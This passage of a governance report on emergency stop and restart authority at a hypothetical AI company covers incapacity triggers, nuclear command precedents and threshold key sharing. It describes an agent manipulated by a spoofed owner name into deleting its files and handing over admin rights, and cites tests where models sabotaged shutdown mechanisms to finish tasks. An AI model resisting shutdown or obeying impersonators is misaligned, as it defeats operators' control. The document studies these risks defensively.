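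Founders' voting arrangements sometimes cover incapacity too. At Zoom, shares with extra votes become ordinary shares six months after the founder, Eric Yuan, dies or becomes incapacitated. Such a clause needs a definition of incapacity and somebody to apply it, or shareholders may end up in court over whether the founder is incapacitated.

Companies are often secretive about their leaders' health. In early January 2009, Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, attributed his weight loss to a hormone imbalance and said he would stay in the job. Nine days later, he took medical leave until the end of June, and Tim Cook ran the company day to day. Jobs had a liver transplant during the leave, and the public learned about it from a newspaper. Apple kept the illness private but made clear who was in charge, and an AI company could do the same.

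US securities rules require a listed company to announce that a chief executive has stepped down, and the regulator's staff have applied similar rules to temporary handovers by senior officers. No rule specifically requires the company to announce an illness. A sick leader therefore has a reason to avoid any formal handover, which would attract attention.

Fidji Simo's illness at OpenAI in 2026 was much more public. Simo oversaw more than half of the workforce and nearly all of the business side, while Sam Altman handled research and computing power, according to Fortune (2026). In early April, she told staff that she was taking medical leave for a chronic condition. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as health issues force key executives to step back* both report that Greg Brockman, the president, took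 over products, while Jason Kwon, Sarah Friar and Denise Dresser, the heads of strategy, finance and revenue, shared the business side.

The Decoder expected Fidji Simo to be away for several weeks. Three months later, after her illness had worsened, she moved to a part-time advisory role (Stanciuc, 2026, *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job*). Brockman kept the ChatGPT product business. The head of marketing also stepped back for health reasons in April, and the chief operating officer changed jobs in the same reshuffle, so Simo's stand-ins were working during a wider upheaval.

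OpenAI had already arranged cover when Simo's leave became public, and she recognised the problem herself. None of these accounts describes her as having authority over model releases, so the episode is weak evidence about what would happen if Altman fell ill. But it shows how easily a few weeks of cover can become permanent, which supports the 30-day limit on Wexcombe's acting holder.

### Choosing a trigger

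Companies can use four kinds of trigger to begin a handover, and each can fail in both directions.

| Trigger | Speed | How it can miss real incapacity | How it can displace a capable leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's own declaration | Immediate | The leader is unconscious or doesn't notice the decline | Someone pressures the leader into signing |
| Doctors' report | Hours to days | A loyal doctor conceals the problem, or examines the leader on a good day | A doctor mistakes a diagnosis for inability to work |
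| Colleagues' vote | Hours to days | Colleagues owe their jobs to the leader | Rivals vote in their own interest |
| Timer after no answer | Minutes | The leader answers but is confused, or an aide answers instead | The leader is on a flight or has a flat battery |

A timer that required Wilson to reply would not have revealed his incapacity, because his wife could have replied for him. To avoid relying on doctors loyal to the president, Robins and Rothschild proposed an official panel of an internist, a neurologist and a psychiatrist. Congress or the Supreme Court would appoint them for a single five-year term. The panel would examine the president regularly and could warn the vice president and the Cabinet, but it wouldn't make the decision. It is sensible to leave the decision to the president's colleagues after doctors have diagnosed the illness, because colleagues know what the job requires.

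How sure a company needs to be depends on the cost of each error. Let *p* be the probability that the leader can't act, *M* the cost of leaving an incapable leader in charge, and *F* the cost of displacing a capable one. Transferring the power is better on average when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a company fails to notice that the person with stop authority is incapacitated, an agent could copy files all weekend, while transferring the authority by mistake might interrupt some work. If the first error is 50 times as harmful, the company should transfer the authority once the probability of incapacity exceeds about 2%, and ten minutes of silence easily justifies that. Declaring a chief executive unfit for the whole job requires much stronger evidence. If the declaration is wrong, the board has carried out something close to a coup, staff may refuse to follow the new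 leader, and future leaders will hide their illnesses. If that error is four times as harmful as waiting when the leader really is unfit, the board should be at least 80% sure. These numbers are only illustrative, but the right threshold depends on how harmful each error is, so using a single trigger for every power is a mistake.

### Wexcombe's rule

Wexcombe keeps its ten-minute timer and adds slower procedures for matters that can wait.

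| Situation | What starts the handover | Time allowed | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned absence, such as an operation | The chief executive's written notice | Starts and ends at the stated times | The head of safety holds stop authority; releases wait |
| Emergency with no answer | Silence on two separate channels | Ten minutes | Stop authority passes down the list of successors |
| Emergency in which the chief executive seems confused or under threat | The head of safety and the committee chair agree | Ten minutes | The head of safety holds stop authority, and nobody can approve a release, for 24 hours |
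| Routine matter, such as a release | No answer outside a planned absence | The chair makes enquiries after 24 hours, and the board meets within 72 hours and decides within a week | The board can choose an acting holder of release authority for 30 days |

The rule in the third row is the most open to abuse because it overrides a leader who is still responding. It therefore requires two people, gives them only the power to stop things, and expires after a day unless the board extends it.

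The board decides by majority whether the chief executive is incapacitated, and nobody in line to take over can vote. Each year the chief executive nominates an independent doctor and authorizes the doctor to tell the board whether the chief executive can perform a written list of tasks. The diagnosis stays private. If the doctor can't report in time, the board decides without the report. The board can also find the chief executive unfit to exercise some powers but not others, which the Twenty-fifth Amendment doesn't allow.

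If the head of safety and the chair have used the third row, the chief executive can't regain stop authority just by answering the telephone. Release authority stays suspended for at least 24 hours after a patient wakes from a general anaesthetic, however well the patient feels. After a board finding, the chief executive can order stops again as soon as they send written notice of recovery. Release authority returns four days after the notice unless two-thirds of the eligible directors vote against it. Until then, the chief executive can't cancel a stop order.

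Suppose a chief executive has a stroke, and the head of safety's calls to them go unanswered at ten on Saturday morning. The committee chair starts making enquiries at ten on Sunday and finds the hospital where the chief executive is being treated. The board meets by ten on Tuesday, chooses an acting holder of release authority, and renews that person's term after 30 days. In the fifth week, the chief executive sends notice of recovery. The doctor reports that the chief executive can follow a short briefing but loses track of a long one. Two-thirds of the eligible directors vote to leave release decisions with the acting holder for another 30 days, and the chief executive resumes their other duties.

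## Choosing who may stop a system and who may restart it

At Wexcombe, the head of safety must wait through ten minutes of silence before ordering a stop. That is quick for a handover but slow if an agent is copying files to an outside server. The company could avoid the wait by letting more people stop a system. The history of nuclear command is the fullest record of what happens when governments share out an emergency power, or decide in advance who may use it if the leader dies.

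### How the United States controls a launch

The president alone can order American forces to use nuclear weapons. Neither Congress nor the defence secretary has to agree, although officers are supposed to refuse an illegal order. The president proves his identity to a military command centre with a code from a card he carries. The centre then sends the crews a coded order, which they compare with codes in their own locked safes. These checks establish who gave the order, but not whether it is sensible.

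The two-person rule keeps anyone below the president from handling or launching a nuclear weapon alone. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to turn both. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, explained that five such crews share control of 50 missiles and that any two crews can launch them, even if the other three refuse.

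Many nuclear weapons also have coded locks, so the crew can't arm them until somebody higher up sends the code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, where a rogue officer or an ally's soldiers might have seized a weapon. For decades, American missile submarines had no such lock controlled from shore, because a submarine that lost contact with Washington still had to be able to fire.

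These measures protect against nearly everyone except the president. They help much less when the president has just died. The vice president inherits the launch authority along with the office, but a surprise attack could kill both before either gave an order.

### Orders from a leader who may be dead

Dwight Eisenhower dealt with this danger by pre-delegation, which let senior commanders use nuclear weapons against an attacker if there was no time to get a decision from the president or no way to reach him. Eisenhower approved the basic authorisation in 1957, and the commanders had detailed instructions by the end of 1959. The National Security Archive at George Washington University has published the declassified records. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that a commander facing a large Russian attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative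 if the telephone line to Washington failed.

Later instructions show that an advance order can be badly suited to the emergency that triggers it. Under Lyndon Johnson, the plan called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, regardless of which had attacked. Johnson's advisers thought this was dangerous, and in October 1968 he approved new instructions that allowed a limited response against the actual attacker. The public record doesn't show whether any American commander has such permission today.

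Each new British prime minister writes identical letters of instruction to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines. Each submarine carries its letter in a safe, and the commander opens it only if an attack has destroyed the British government. Former prime ministers and officials have confirmed that the letters exist, but their contents remain secret, and officials destroy them unopened when a prime minister leaves office. The historian Peter Hennessy and others have reported that the likely choices are to retaliate, not to retaliate, to let the commander decide, or to put the submarine under an ally's command. They also report that the commander's checks include whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The letters depend on the submarines being able to fire without a code from shore, which the British government has confirmed they can do.

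The evidence for the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called the "Dead Hand", is weaker. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Most of what is known about how it works comes from former Soviet officers such as Valery Yarynich, and from the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed several of them. By their account, leaders would switch the system on during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and communications with the high command failed, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers reportedly considered leaving out the officers but decided against it.

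| Arrangement | What it does for "always" | What it costs in "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's instructions | Forces can respond even if an attack kills the president or cuts communications | Several commanders with partial information could each begin a nuclear war |
| Letters of last resort | A single submarine can act after the whole government has gone | A crew has the means to fire by itself, and could wrongly conclude that Britain has been destroyed |
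| Perimeter | Retaliation doesn't depend on any leader surviving | Faulty sensors and a communications failure could leave the decision to a few duty officers |

All three arrangements protect the ability to retaliate. A company that copied them directly would be copying the wrong half of the problem.

### Why an order to stop is different

A company should let many people stop an AI system but only a few restart it. Nuclear planners put nearly all their safeguards around the order to act because nobody can recall a ballistic missile. But an order to stop an AI model is usually reversible, since the model weights stay on the company's computers and engineers can start the model again. The irreversible harm comes from letting a dangerous model keep running or from restarting it too early.

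Because of the same difference, silence from an AI company's leaders can safely mean stop, whereas under Perimeter it helps to set off a launch. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt dangerous machines, describes how railways used silence this way in the nineteenth century. Crews warned a following train by clipping small explosive charges to the track. A driver who ran over one had to stop, and under the 1898 rule book he had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Some engineers now propose computer chips that work only while somebody keeps renewing their authorisation. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework for responding when AI systems escape human control, likewise calls for automatic safeguards that disconnect a system if the safeguards themselves fail.

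Aviation regulators already treat stopping and restarting differently. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the model on 11 March, European regulators on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. Each could act in its own airspace without waiting for the others, and all three acted before anyone knew the cause. The United States kept the model grounded for 20 months. Its regulator set no date in advance for the return to service, and required new software and other corrections on every aircraft before it flew again.

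A rough calculation shows how far a company might go. Let one mistaken stop cost 1. Suppose a dangerous event happens once every five years and costs 500 if nobody stops it, an average loss of 100 a year. Each of *n* people has an even chance of noticing the danger and acting, and each also makes one mistaken stop every ten years. The expected yearly cost is

100 × 0.5^*n* + 0.1*n*.

This comes to about 50 with one person and is lowest, at about 1.1, with nine. If all forty of Wexcombe's night engineers could stop the system at any time, it would be 4, which is worse than with nine people but far better than with one.

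Restarting gives the opposite answer. Suppose one in ten proposed restarts is unsafe, an unsafe restart costs 500, and each of *k* people who must approve it has a one-in-ten chance of missing the problem. If every approval adds a delay that costs 1, the expected cost of each restart is

50 × 0.1^*k* + *k*.

That is 6 with one approver, 2.5 with two and just over 3 with three. These inputs are invented, but the pattern holds under fairly large changes to them as long as a missed danger does far more harm than a mistaken stop. The calculation also assumes that people judge independently, which they often don't.

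### What reactor operators may do

Nuclear power stations are a closer comparison than nuclear missiles, because the most important emergency power is the power to shut the system down. US rules (10 CFR 50.54) allow only licensed operators to handle a reactor's controls. One must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running, and a senior operator must be in the control room. An industry standard endorsed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives operators both the authority and the responsibility to shut the reactor down if they think its safety is in jeopardy, so they don't have to call the company's chief executive first.

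After an unexpected shutdown, the same standard requires somebody to work out the cause and decide that the reactor is safe to run before it returns to power. On 25 February 1983 the automatic shutdown failed at the Salem plant in New Jersey, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand within about half a minute. Investigators then found that the automatic system had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator happened to shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment, and the plant had restarted with the fault still there. In response, the commission required power companies to have a proper procedure for reviewing such shutdowns before a restart.

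The operator on duty at a nuclear reactor can shut it down immediately, but someone else has to check the evidence before it restarts. The same arrangement can work for AI systems, even though the engineers who monitor AI agents have no licence comparable to a reactor operator's, which requires long training and examinations on a machine that engineers understand well.

After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required oil refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. Limiting who can order a shutdown makes sense at a refinery, because an abrupt one can release the heat and pressure that the running process keeps under control.

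### The state of the rules for AI

In October 2026, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote that somebody with the right authority must "always be able to pause or shut down a model", even halfway through a task (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He was addressing companies that use AI models, and he wanted them to treat a model as they would any powerful insider who might make mistakes or fall under an attacker's influence. To meet this standard, a company must be able to stop a model even when the person usually authorised to do so is in intensive care. The principle leaves each company to decide whom to authorise.

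The AI companies' published rules don't settle who may stop a system or who may restart it. Perez compared forty laws, standards and company policies and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None specifies who may authorise a restart, or on what evidence. The frontier safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind include commitments to delay or withhold a model, but no procedure for halting one that is already running.

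He also looked at how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two AI models from rival companies classified reports in a public database of AI incidents, and he settled their disagreements. In 972 of 1,213 incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. In 340 of those 972, somebody could have stopped it and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something needed for it was missing. In four-fifths of these cases, it was legal or institutional authority.

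That seems to support giving many people the right to stop a system, but the result is different for systems that act on their own. Of the 35 cases where such a system had no workable stop, 30 lacked the technology for one. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about a company like Wexcombe. The sample also leans towards failures, because a stop that prevents harm seldom makes the news. And before he resolved their differences, the two AI models agreed only 60% of the time on whether a stop had been possible. The figures are good evidence that people often leave harmful systems running, but they don't reliably show why.

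### Stopping a system that people rely on

A mistaken stop does a company little harm if it interrupts one internal agent, but it can seriously harm other people if a hospital uses the model to sort urgent cases or a bank uses it to approve payments.

Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 shows that a stop can affect more people than intended. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against the method of bypassing safeguards that had worried the government. Like most stops, this one was reversible, but customers lost the models for up to 19 days.

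A stop can also leave a system in a dangerous condition. In July 2013, a railway crew parked a train full of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. When its lead locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters put out the fire and switched off the power, as the railway's instructions directed. Without a running engine, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. An AI agent that stops partway through a task may likewise leave a payment incomplete or a scheduled job set to start an hour later.

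These are reasons to prepare for a stop and to keep it as narrow as the danger allows. Perez wants hospitals, banks and utilities to be legally required to maintain a minimum service during an AI shutdown, enough to sort patients by urgency or authorise payments. Gruetzemacher adds that such preparation makes leaders more willing to order a shutdown when they need one. He also wants more drastic measures to require approval from a higher authority, since shutting down power or communications could threaten billions of people. By that reasoning, an engineer may be allowed to pause one agent but not to cut off every hospital that uses the model.

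### Misuse and hesitation

Anyone who can stop a system can also stop it out of spite or for advantage. One British rail operator counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused an average delay of about 19 minutes. At an AI company, an angry employee could halt a rival team's project the night before a deadline, or an executive could use a shutdown to pressure the board.

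Outsiders may also try to use the right to stop a system. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges after a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's. A company therefore needs to verify who is giving the order, and the check has to run outside the agent. An outside check also helps when an agent resists being stopped. In one set of experiments he cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. The tests were artificial, but they are a good reason to stop an agent by closing its accounts and its program instead of asking it to stop.

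Customers worry instead about the supplier's bargaining power. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) argue that a supplier who can withdraw a model has such power over an army that depends on the model, even if the supplier never uses that power. Their argument is conceptual, but the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic makes the concern easy to understand. They recommend that military customers keep ready either a replacement model or a simpler way of working without one. A supplier can ease the worry by recording a safety reason for every stop and settling commercial disputes through the contract.

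Hesitation may be a bigger problem than misuse. On 27 February 2026, an escalator at a station near Boston trapped Steven McCluskey by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign urging people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue doesn't prove that the campaign worked, but the first case shows that people can be far from acting independently of one another, which the calculation for nine people assumed they would do.

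Trained professionals hesitate too. When a landing approach becomes unstable, airline pilots are supposed to abandon it and go around for another try. They do so only about 3% of the time, even though they know the rule and have the controls in their hands. An engineer who might lose the company a week's work by pausing an agent has at least as much reason to wait and see.

### Wexcombe's stop and restart rights

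Wexcombe gives every engineer on duty a small part of its stop authority. Five are on duty at any hour, so with the four senior people in the first row of the table, nine people can pause an agent without waiting for anyone. The head of security is one of the four, and no longer has to find someone entitled to give the order while an agent misbehaves.

| Action | Who may take it | Review or condition |
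|---|---|---|
| Pause one internal agent | Any engineer on duty; the chief executive, head of safety, chief scientist or head of security | A duty manager at the other site reviews it within 4 hours |
| Stop all internal agents | Any of the same four senior people | The committee chair reviews it within 24 hours |
| Stop the model for customers | The chief executive, or the next person in the order of succession after ten minutes without an answer | The committee chair reviews it within 12 hours |
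| Restart one agent after a harmless fault | A safety tester and a duty manager together | They must record the cause, and the agent gets no new permissions |
| Restart anything else | The holder of release authority | The head of safety must first confirm in writing that it is safe |

Stopping service to customers does the most harm to outsiders, so the rule for that stop is slower and its review comes sooner than the review for internal agents. Wexcombe keeps an older version of the model, without access to any tools, ready for hospitals and other essential customers. The older version may share the fault that caused the shutdown, so the person ordering the stop can withhold it. Any employee who isn't on duty can raise an alarm with the engineers, much as a refinery worker can recommend a shutdown.

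The fourth row is a narrow exception to Wexcombe's rule that releases wait when the chief executive is away. Without it, every mistaken pause on a Friday evening could mean losing a weekend's work, and engineers would learn not to pause anything. The board grants this right directly, so it remains in force if the chief executive dies. For any other restart, the head of safety's refusal holds unless the board overrules it. If the head of safety has died or can't be reached, a senior tester the board has approved in advance gives the confirmation.

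How soon a system should restart depends on what went wrong. After an accident, Gruetzemacher wants automatic breakers to cut the system off and allow a quick reset. If an AI system is working against its operators, he wants the restrictions to stay until people have removed the threat, because lifting them early would bring back the original danger. An agent that copied files to an outside server should be treated as working against its operators until someone proves otherwise. Wexcombe's engineers would cancel its credentials and look for copies of it elsewhere, then run it without a network connection before the head of safety considered a restart. They would also save its logs before cutting the power, since a sudden loss of power can destroy them.

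Wexcombe also needs a rule for reviews that nobody completes in time. Perez recommends that a government's emergency order to halt an AI system should expire after a short period unless officials justify it again, so that a regulator cannot keep a company's system halted indefinitely. Inside a company, automatic expiry would be dangerous, because an unsafe agent could restart if its reviewer died or was distracted and missed the deadline. At Wexcombe the stop therefore stays in force, and the overdue review passes to the committee chair, or to the whole board if the chair missed it. For the same reason, nobody may review a stop they ordered.

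The reviewer examines what the system did and whether the stop was too broad. An engineer who stopped an agent in good faith can't lose pay or a promotion over it, even if the agent turns out to have been harmless. Someone who repeatedly stops systems without a plausible reason loses the right to stop them, and deliberate sabotage is a disciplinary matter. Wexcombe applies the same review when an engineer saw a warning and left the agent running, because most people will avoid stopping a system if only those who stop one have to explain themselves.

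## Keeping keys and credentials usable when their holders are lost

Nine people at Wexcombe are now allowed to pause an agent without asking anyone, but they all sign in through a system that the head of security runs. If that system fails in the week the head of security dies, all nine could be unable to log in and pause an agent.

Spare copies of a password protect a company against losing it, but they also give thieves more chances to steal it. A company can instead use cryptography to divide a secret into parts that several people must combine to use it. This method suits some of an AI company's credentials but is a bad choice for others.

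### What a company must be able to recover

| Credential | What it is for | If nobody can use it | If the wrong person uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator account with the cloud provider | Controlling rented computers and everyone else's access | The company can't add or remove users, and the provider may take days to verify a new administrator | An intruder can lock everyone else out |
| Access to model weights | Opening the stored model, usually with an encryption key | The company can't load the model on new machines, and may have to train it again | A thief can copy the model, and nobody can recall the copy |
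| Signing keys | Proving that software or a command came from the company | Engineers can't install a safety fix | Computers accept harmful software as genuine |
| Means to stop jobs | Ending a program that is running | Agents keep working | The company loses some work and restarts |

The stop credential, in the last row, does the least harm if misused, so a company can give many people their own. Very few people should be able to access the weights, and no one should be able to do so alone.

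A company can also be locked out of its cloud account if a founder opened it with a personal email address and mobile number. If the founder dies and the phone carrier closes the number, the company can't receive the codes for resetting the password. The company should move such accounts to addresses it owns while the founder is still there to approve the change.

### From one keyholder to two

QuadrigaCX, a Canadian cryptocurrency exchange, seemed to have too few keyholders. When its co-founder and chief executive, Gerald Cotten, died in December 2018, he was apparently the only person with the credentials for its customers' money. The exchange collapsed in 2019, and 76,000 investors lost at least $169 million, according to the Ontario Securities Commission's *OSC publishes investigative report of QuadrigaCX* (2020).

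The commission's staff instead found that Cotten had lost or misappropriated most of the money before he died, as Investment Executive reported. About $115 million of the losses came from his fraudulent trading, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OSC Documents the Demise of QuadrigaCX Crypto Exchange*. No court or tribunal has tested these findings.

The case is weak evidence about lost keys but good evidence that a single keyholder is dangerous even while alive, because nobody else could check whether the money was there. The head of an AI company with sole access to its weights could likewise copy them without a colleague finding out.

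Some AI companies require two people for access to model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the rule the company had introduced by the time it released Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs the weights must sign in with a physical security key and give a reason, and a second person must approve the request at the time. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights, so that such large files would take longer to steal. In June 2024, OpenAI described a similar system that requires approval from more than one person and grants permissions that expire.

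These controls mainly protect against theft. Anthropic designed its 2025 protections against outside criminals and employees who don't work with the weights. It excluded "sophisticated insiders", who include anyone who has or can request access to the systems that process the weights. A head of security would probably be one of them.

A two-person rule can also make a lockout more likely. If only two people have access rights, both are needed, and each has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable, the chance that the weights become inaccessible is almost 10%, compared with 5% if one person could act alone. The company needs to give these rights to more than two people and let any two of them act together.

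At most companies the rule is set in software. Whoever administers that software can change the rule, so the administrator account needs a stronger kind of protection.

### Splitting a secret

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret among *n* people so that any *k* of them can recover it. This is called a threshold scheme. In a "2-of-3" scheme, any two of the three holders are enough. Shamir's method works because two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through one point.

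A small example uses arithmetic modulo 17, in which the only numbers are 0 to 16 and counting returns to 0 after 16, as on a clock with 17 hours. Suppose the secret is 11. The person setting up the scheme picks a slope at random, say 3, which gives the line

f(x) = 11 + 3x (mod 17).

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. Each holder gets the height at another point:

- f(1) = 14
- f(2) = 17, which is 0 modulo 17
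- f(3) = 20, which is 3 modulo 17

If the second holder dies, the first and third can still find the line. Its slope is

(3 − 14) / (3 − 1) = −11/2.

Modulo 17, −11 is the same as 6, so the slope is 6/2 = 3. Going back one step from the first share gives the secret, 14 − 3 = 11.

The first holder alone learns nothing about the secret from the number 14. For every possible secret from 0 to 16, exactly one line passes through that secret and the first holder's point, and all 17 lines are equally likely. Losing a share is therefore much safer than losing half of a password, which gives a thief half the answer. For a threshold of three, the scheme uses a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola. Real systems use an enormous prime number in place of 17, since anybody could try all 17 possible secrets.

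The basic scheme is vulnerable when the secret is used, because the computer that combines the holders' shares then contains the whole secret. A thief who controls that computer can steal the secret without having any shares. Companies can reduce this risk by combining the shares inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key without revealing it.

### Choosing how many holders

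Let *p* be the chance that any one holder loses a share, through death, dismissal or a broken device. If the losses are independent, the chance that a *k*-of-*n* key stays usable is

Σ C(n,i) (1 − p)^i p^(n−i), summed over i from k to n.

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* holders still have their shares. If 1 − *p* is instead the chance of stealing one share, the same sum gives the chance that a thief collects enough shares. The table uses a 5% chance of loss and a 2% chance of theft for each share.

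| Scheme | Chance the key stays usable | Chance a thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 95% | 2% |
| 3-of-3 | 85.7% | 0.0008% |
| 2-of-3 | 99.3% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-5 | 99.9% | 0.008% |

Requiring all three holders protects very well against thieves but fails one time in seven. On these assumptions, 3-of-5 is better than 2-of-3 in both columns, but it requires training and keeping track of two more people.

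The International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members are experts in this subject, chose a 3-of-3 scheme for its 2025 election. Decrypting the result required key parts from all three trustees, so that no two could collude to read individual votes or change the outcome. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* and heise online's *WTF* report that, after a month of voting for seven posts, one trustee turned out to have irretrievably lost his part. Nobody could count the votes, so the association had to hold the election again.

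The trustee resigned, and the association decided to require only two of the three keys in future, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). By the numbers in the table, this makes a lockout about 20 times less likely and a theft about 150 times more likely. The change still makes sense for an election, since an association can repeat a vote. An AI company that lost the only key to its weights might have to repeat months of training.

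### Losing several shares at once

The calculation multiplies the holders' chances together, which is correct only if their losses are independent. But one accident or dispute can remove several holders, and they may all keep their shares on the same faulty model of device. If there is a 1% chance of an event that destroys every share, the chance of losing a 3-of-5 key rises from about 0.1% to 1.1%, and adding holders cannot bring it below 1%. Thefts can also be linked, for instance if all five holders store their shares in the same password manager.

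Storing the shares of a key at three locations is safer than storing them at two. If a company divides five shares between two sites and needs three to use the key, one site must hold at least three. A fire there would destroy the key, and a burglar there could use the key without the shares at the other site. With a third site, the company can divide the shares two, two and one. It would still have at least three shares after losing any one site, and no single site would hold enough to use the key.

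### Shares that go missing unnoticed

A lost share does little harm if somebody replaces it quickly. Suppose each holder of a 3-of-5 key has a 5% yearly chance of losing their share. If the company checks and replaces the shares every year, the chance of a lockout over five years is about 0.6%. If nobody checks for five years, each share has a 23% chance of being lost, and the chance of a lockout is about 8%.

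Even regular checks can miss a loss. Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 1997 to 2001, wrote in his 2010 memoir that the codes on Bill Clinton's nuclear identification card were missing for months around the year 2000. A Pentagon official was supposed to inspect them every month. Each time, an aide said the president had the codes but was too busy to see anyone, and the official left without inspecting them. The loss was discovered only when the codes were due to be replaced.

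Robert Patterson, a military aide who carried Clinton's briefcase of war plans, gave a different account. He wrote that Clinton admitted in January 1998 that he had mislaid the card. The two men may have been describing separate losses, or one of them may have the date wrong. Both accounts come from memoirs, and the official record doesn't settle the matter. If Shelton is right, the monthly inspection failed because the official accepted someone's word instead of checking the card. An inspector should see the card, or ask its holder to do something that requires it.

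### The internet's root key

One well-documented shared key protects the domain name system, which turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses of computers. DNSSEC, a set of digital signatures, lets computers detect forged answers, and all those signatures ultimately depend on one root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages the key through its IANA service.

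IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the hardware that contains the key. The officers have no ties to ICANN. Each of the two sites, in California and Virginia, has its own seven officers. Seven other people hold shares of the recovery key that protects the backups, and any five of them can rebuild that key. They must prove every year that they still have their shares.

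An officer's credential is a card that stays in a deposit box, inside a safe, at the site. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), opening the box takes two keys, one kept by the officer and the other by a staff member. If the officer disappears, staff can drill the box open and retrieve the card. Every card has the same published PIN, 11223344, presumably so that nobody loses access by forgetting a PIN.

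IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists everyone who has held one of the 21 seats since 2010. Seventeen seats have changed hands, two of them twice. This turnover of about 5.5% a year is close to the figure in the table above, though most holders left in an orderly way. An exception was Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher with a recovery share, who died in April 2021. His successor took over in 2022. In the meantime six holders remained, and five were enough to use the recovery key.

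The scheme had its hardest year in 2020, though none of the trouble came from a holder dying or being careless. On 11 February, the day before a signing ceremony, staff tried to replace the lock on one of the safes. Davies (2020), who runs the IANA service, recalls in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that the combination was right but the bolt wouldn't move. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days and set off the safe's defences against drilling. Davies worried that the officers would have to fly home before the safe was open. The ceremony took place four days late.

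Then the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. According to Domain Incite, without a ceremony that spring, computers that check the signatures would have begun rejecting answers in July. Four of the seven officers sent their credentials to staff in Los Angeles, who used them while the officers watched by video. The staff signed nine months' worth of keys instead of the usual three, so nobody would need to meet again until February 2021.

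Myasoedov (2020) objected on a public mailing list that using the credentials without their holders would shatter confidence in the whole arrangement. His objection had merit, because for one morning the employees had the power that the outsiders were there to keep from them. ICANN reduced the damage by getting its board's approval, broadcasting the ceremony and letting the absent officers interrupt it. But the officers' consent was essential, and a company can't get that from someone who is unconscious.

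Davies admits that the design allowed for an emergency ceremony without enough officers, but that nobody had properly defined what would trigger one. The officers are scattered worldwide, which makes it hard for them to conspire but also hard to meet, and Davies calls this scattering "basically your worst enemy" in this kind of recovery.

ICANN had weeks to improvise, and its policy assumes 30 days' notice for a ceremony. Wexcombe wants to be able to stop an agent within ten minutes, so a stop command should never depend on assembling a quorum.

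### The 2026 key change

A new root key has been signing since 11 October 2026. The old key no longer signs but remains valid until January 2027, when IANA plans to revoke it, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. IANA expects to remove the old key from public listings in March, and its *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules the key itself to be deleted on 29 April.

IANA published the new key in January 2025, 21 months before using it, to give computers around the world time to store it. According to ICANN, more than 95% of the systems that report their status had stored it by July 2026. A few systems still failed in October. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes an administrator whose older mail servers could no longer look up signed domains, and a home router that recognised only the old key.

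ICANN had meant to change the DNS root key every three years, but the previous change was in 2018. The pandemic and a switch to new hardware delayed the next one. Even an organisation whose job includes managing such keys can fall five years behind, so an AI company that has never changed its signing keys should expect some forgotten machines to stop working when it does.

### When a holder leaves

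Copying a departing holder's share for the successor is a mistake, because the former holder may have kept a copy that still works. In a 2-of-3 scheme, two former holders who kept their shares could together recover the secret without anyone at the company knowing.

The remaining holders should instead change all the shares while keeping the secret. In the worked example, suppose the third holder leaves. The others choose a random line that passes through zero, such as 2x, and add it to the old one:

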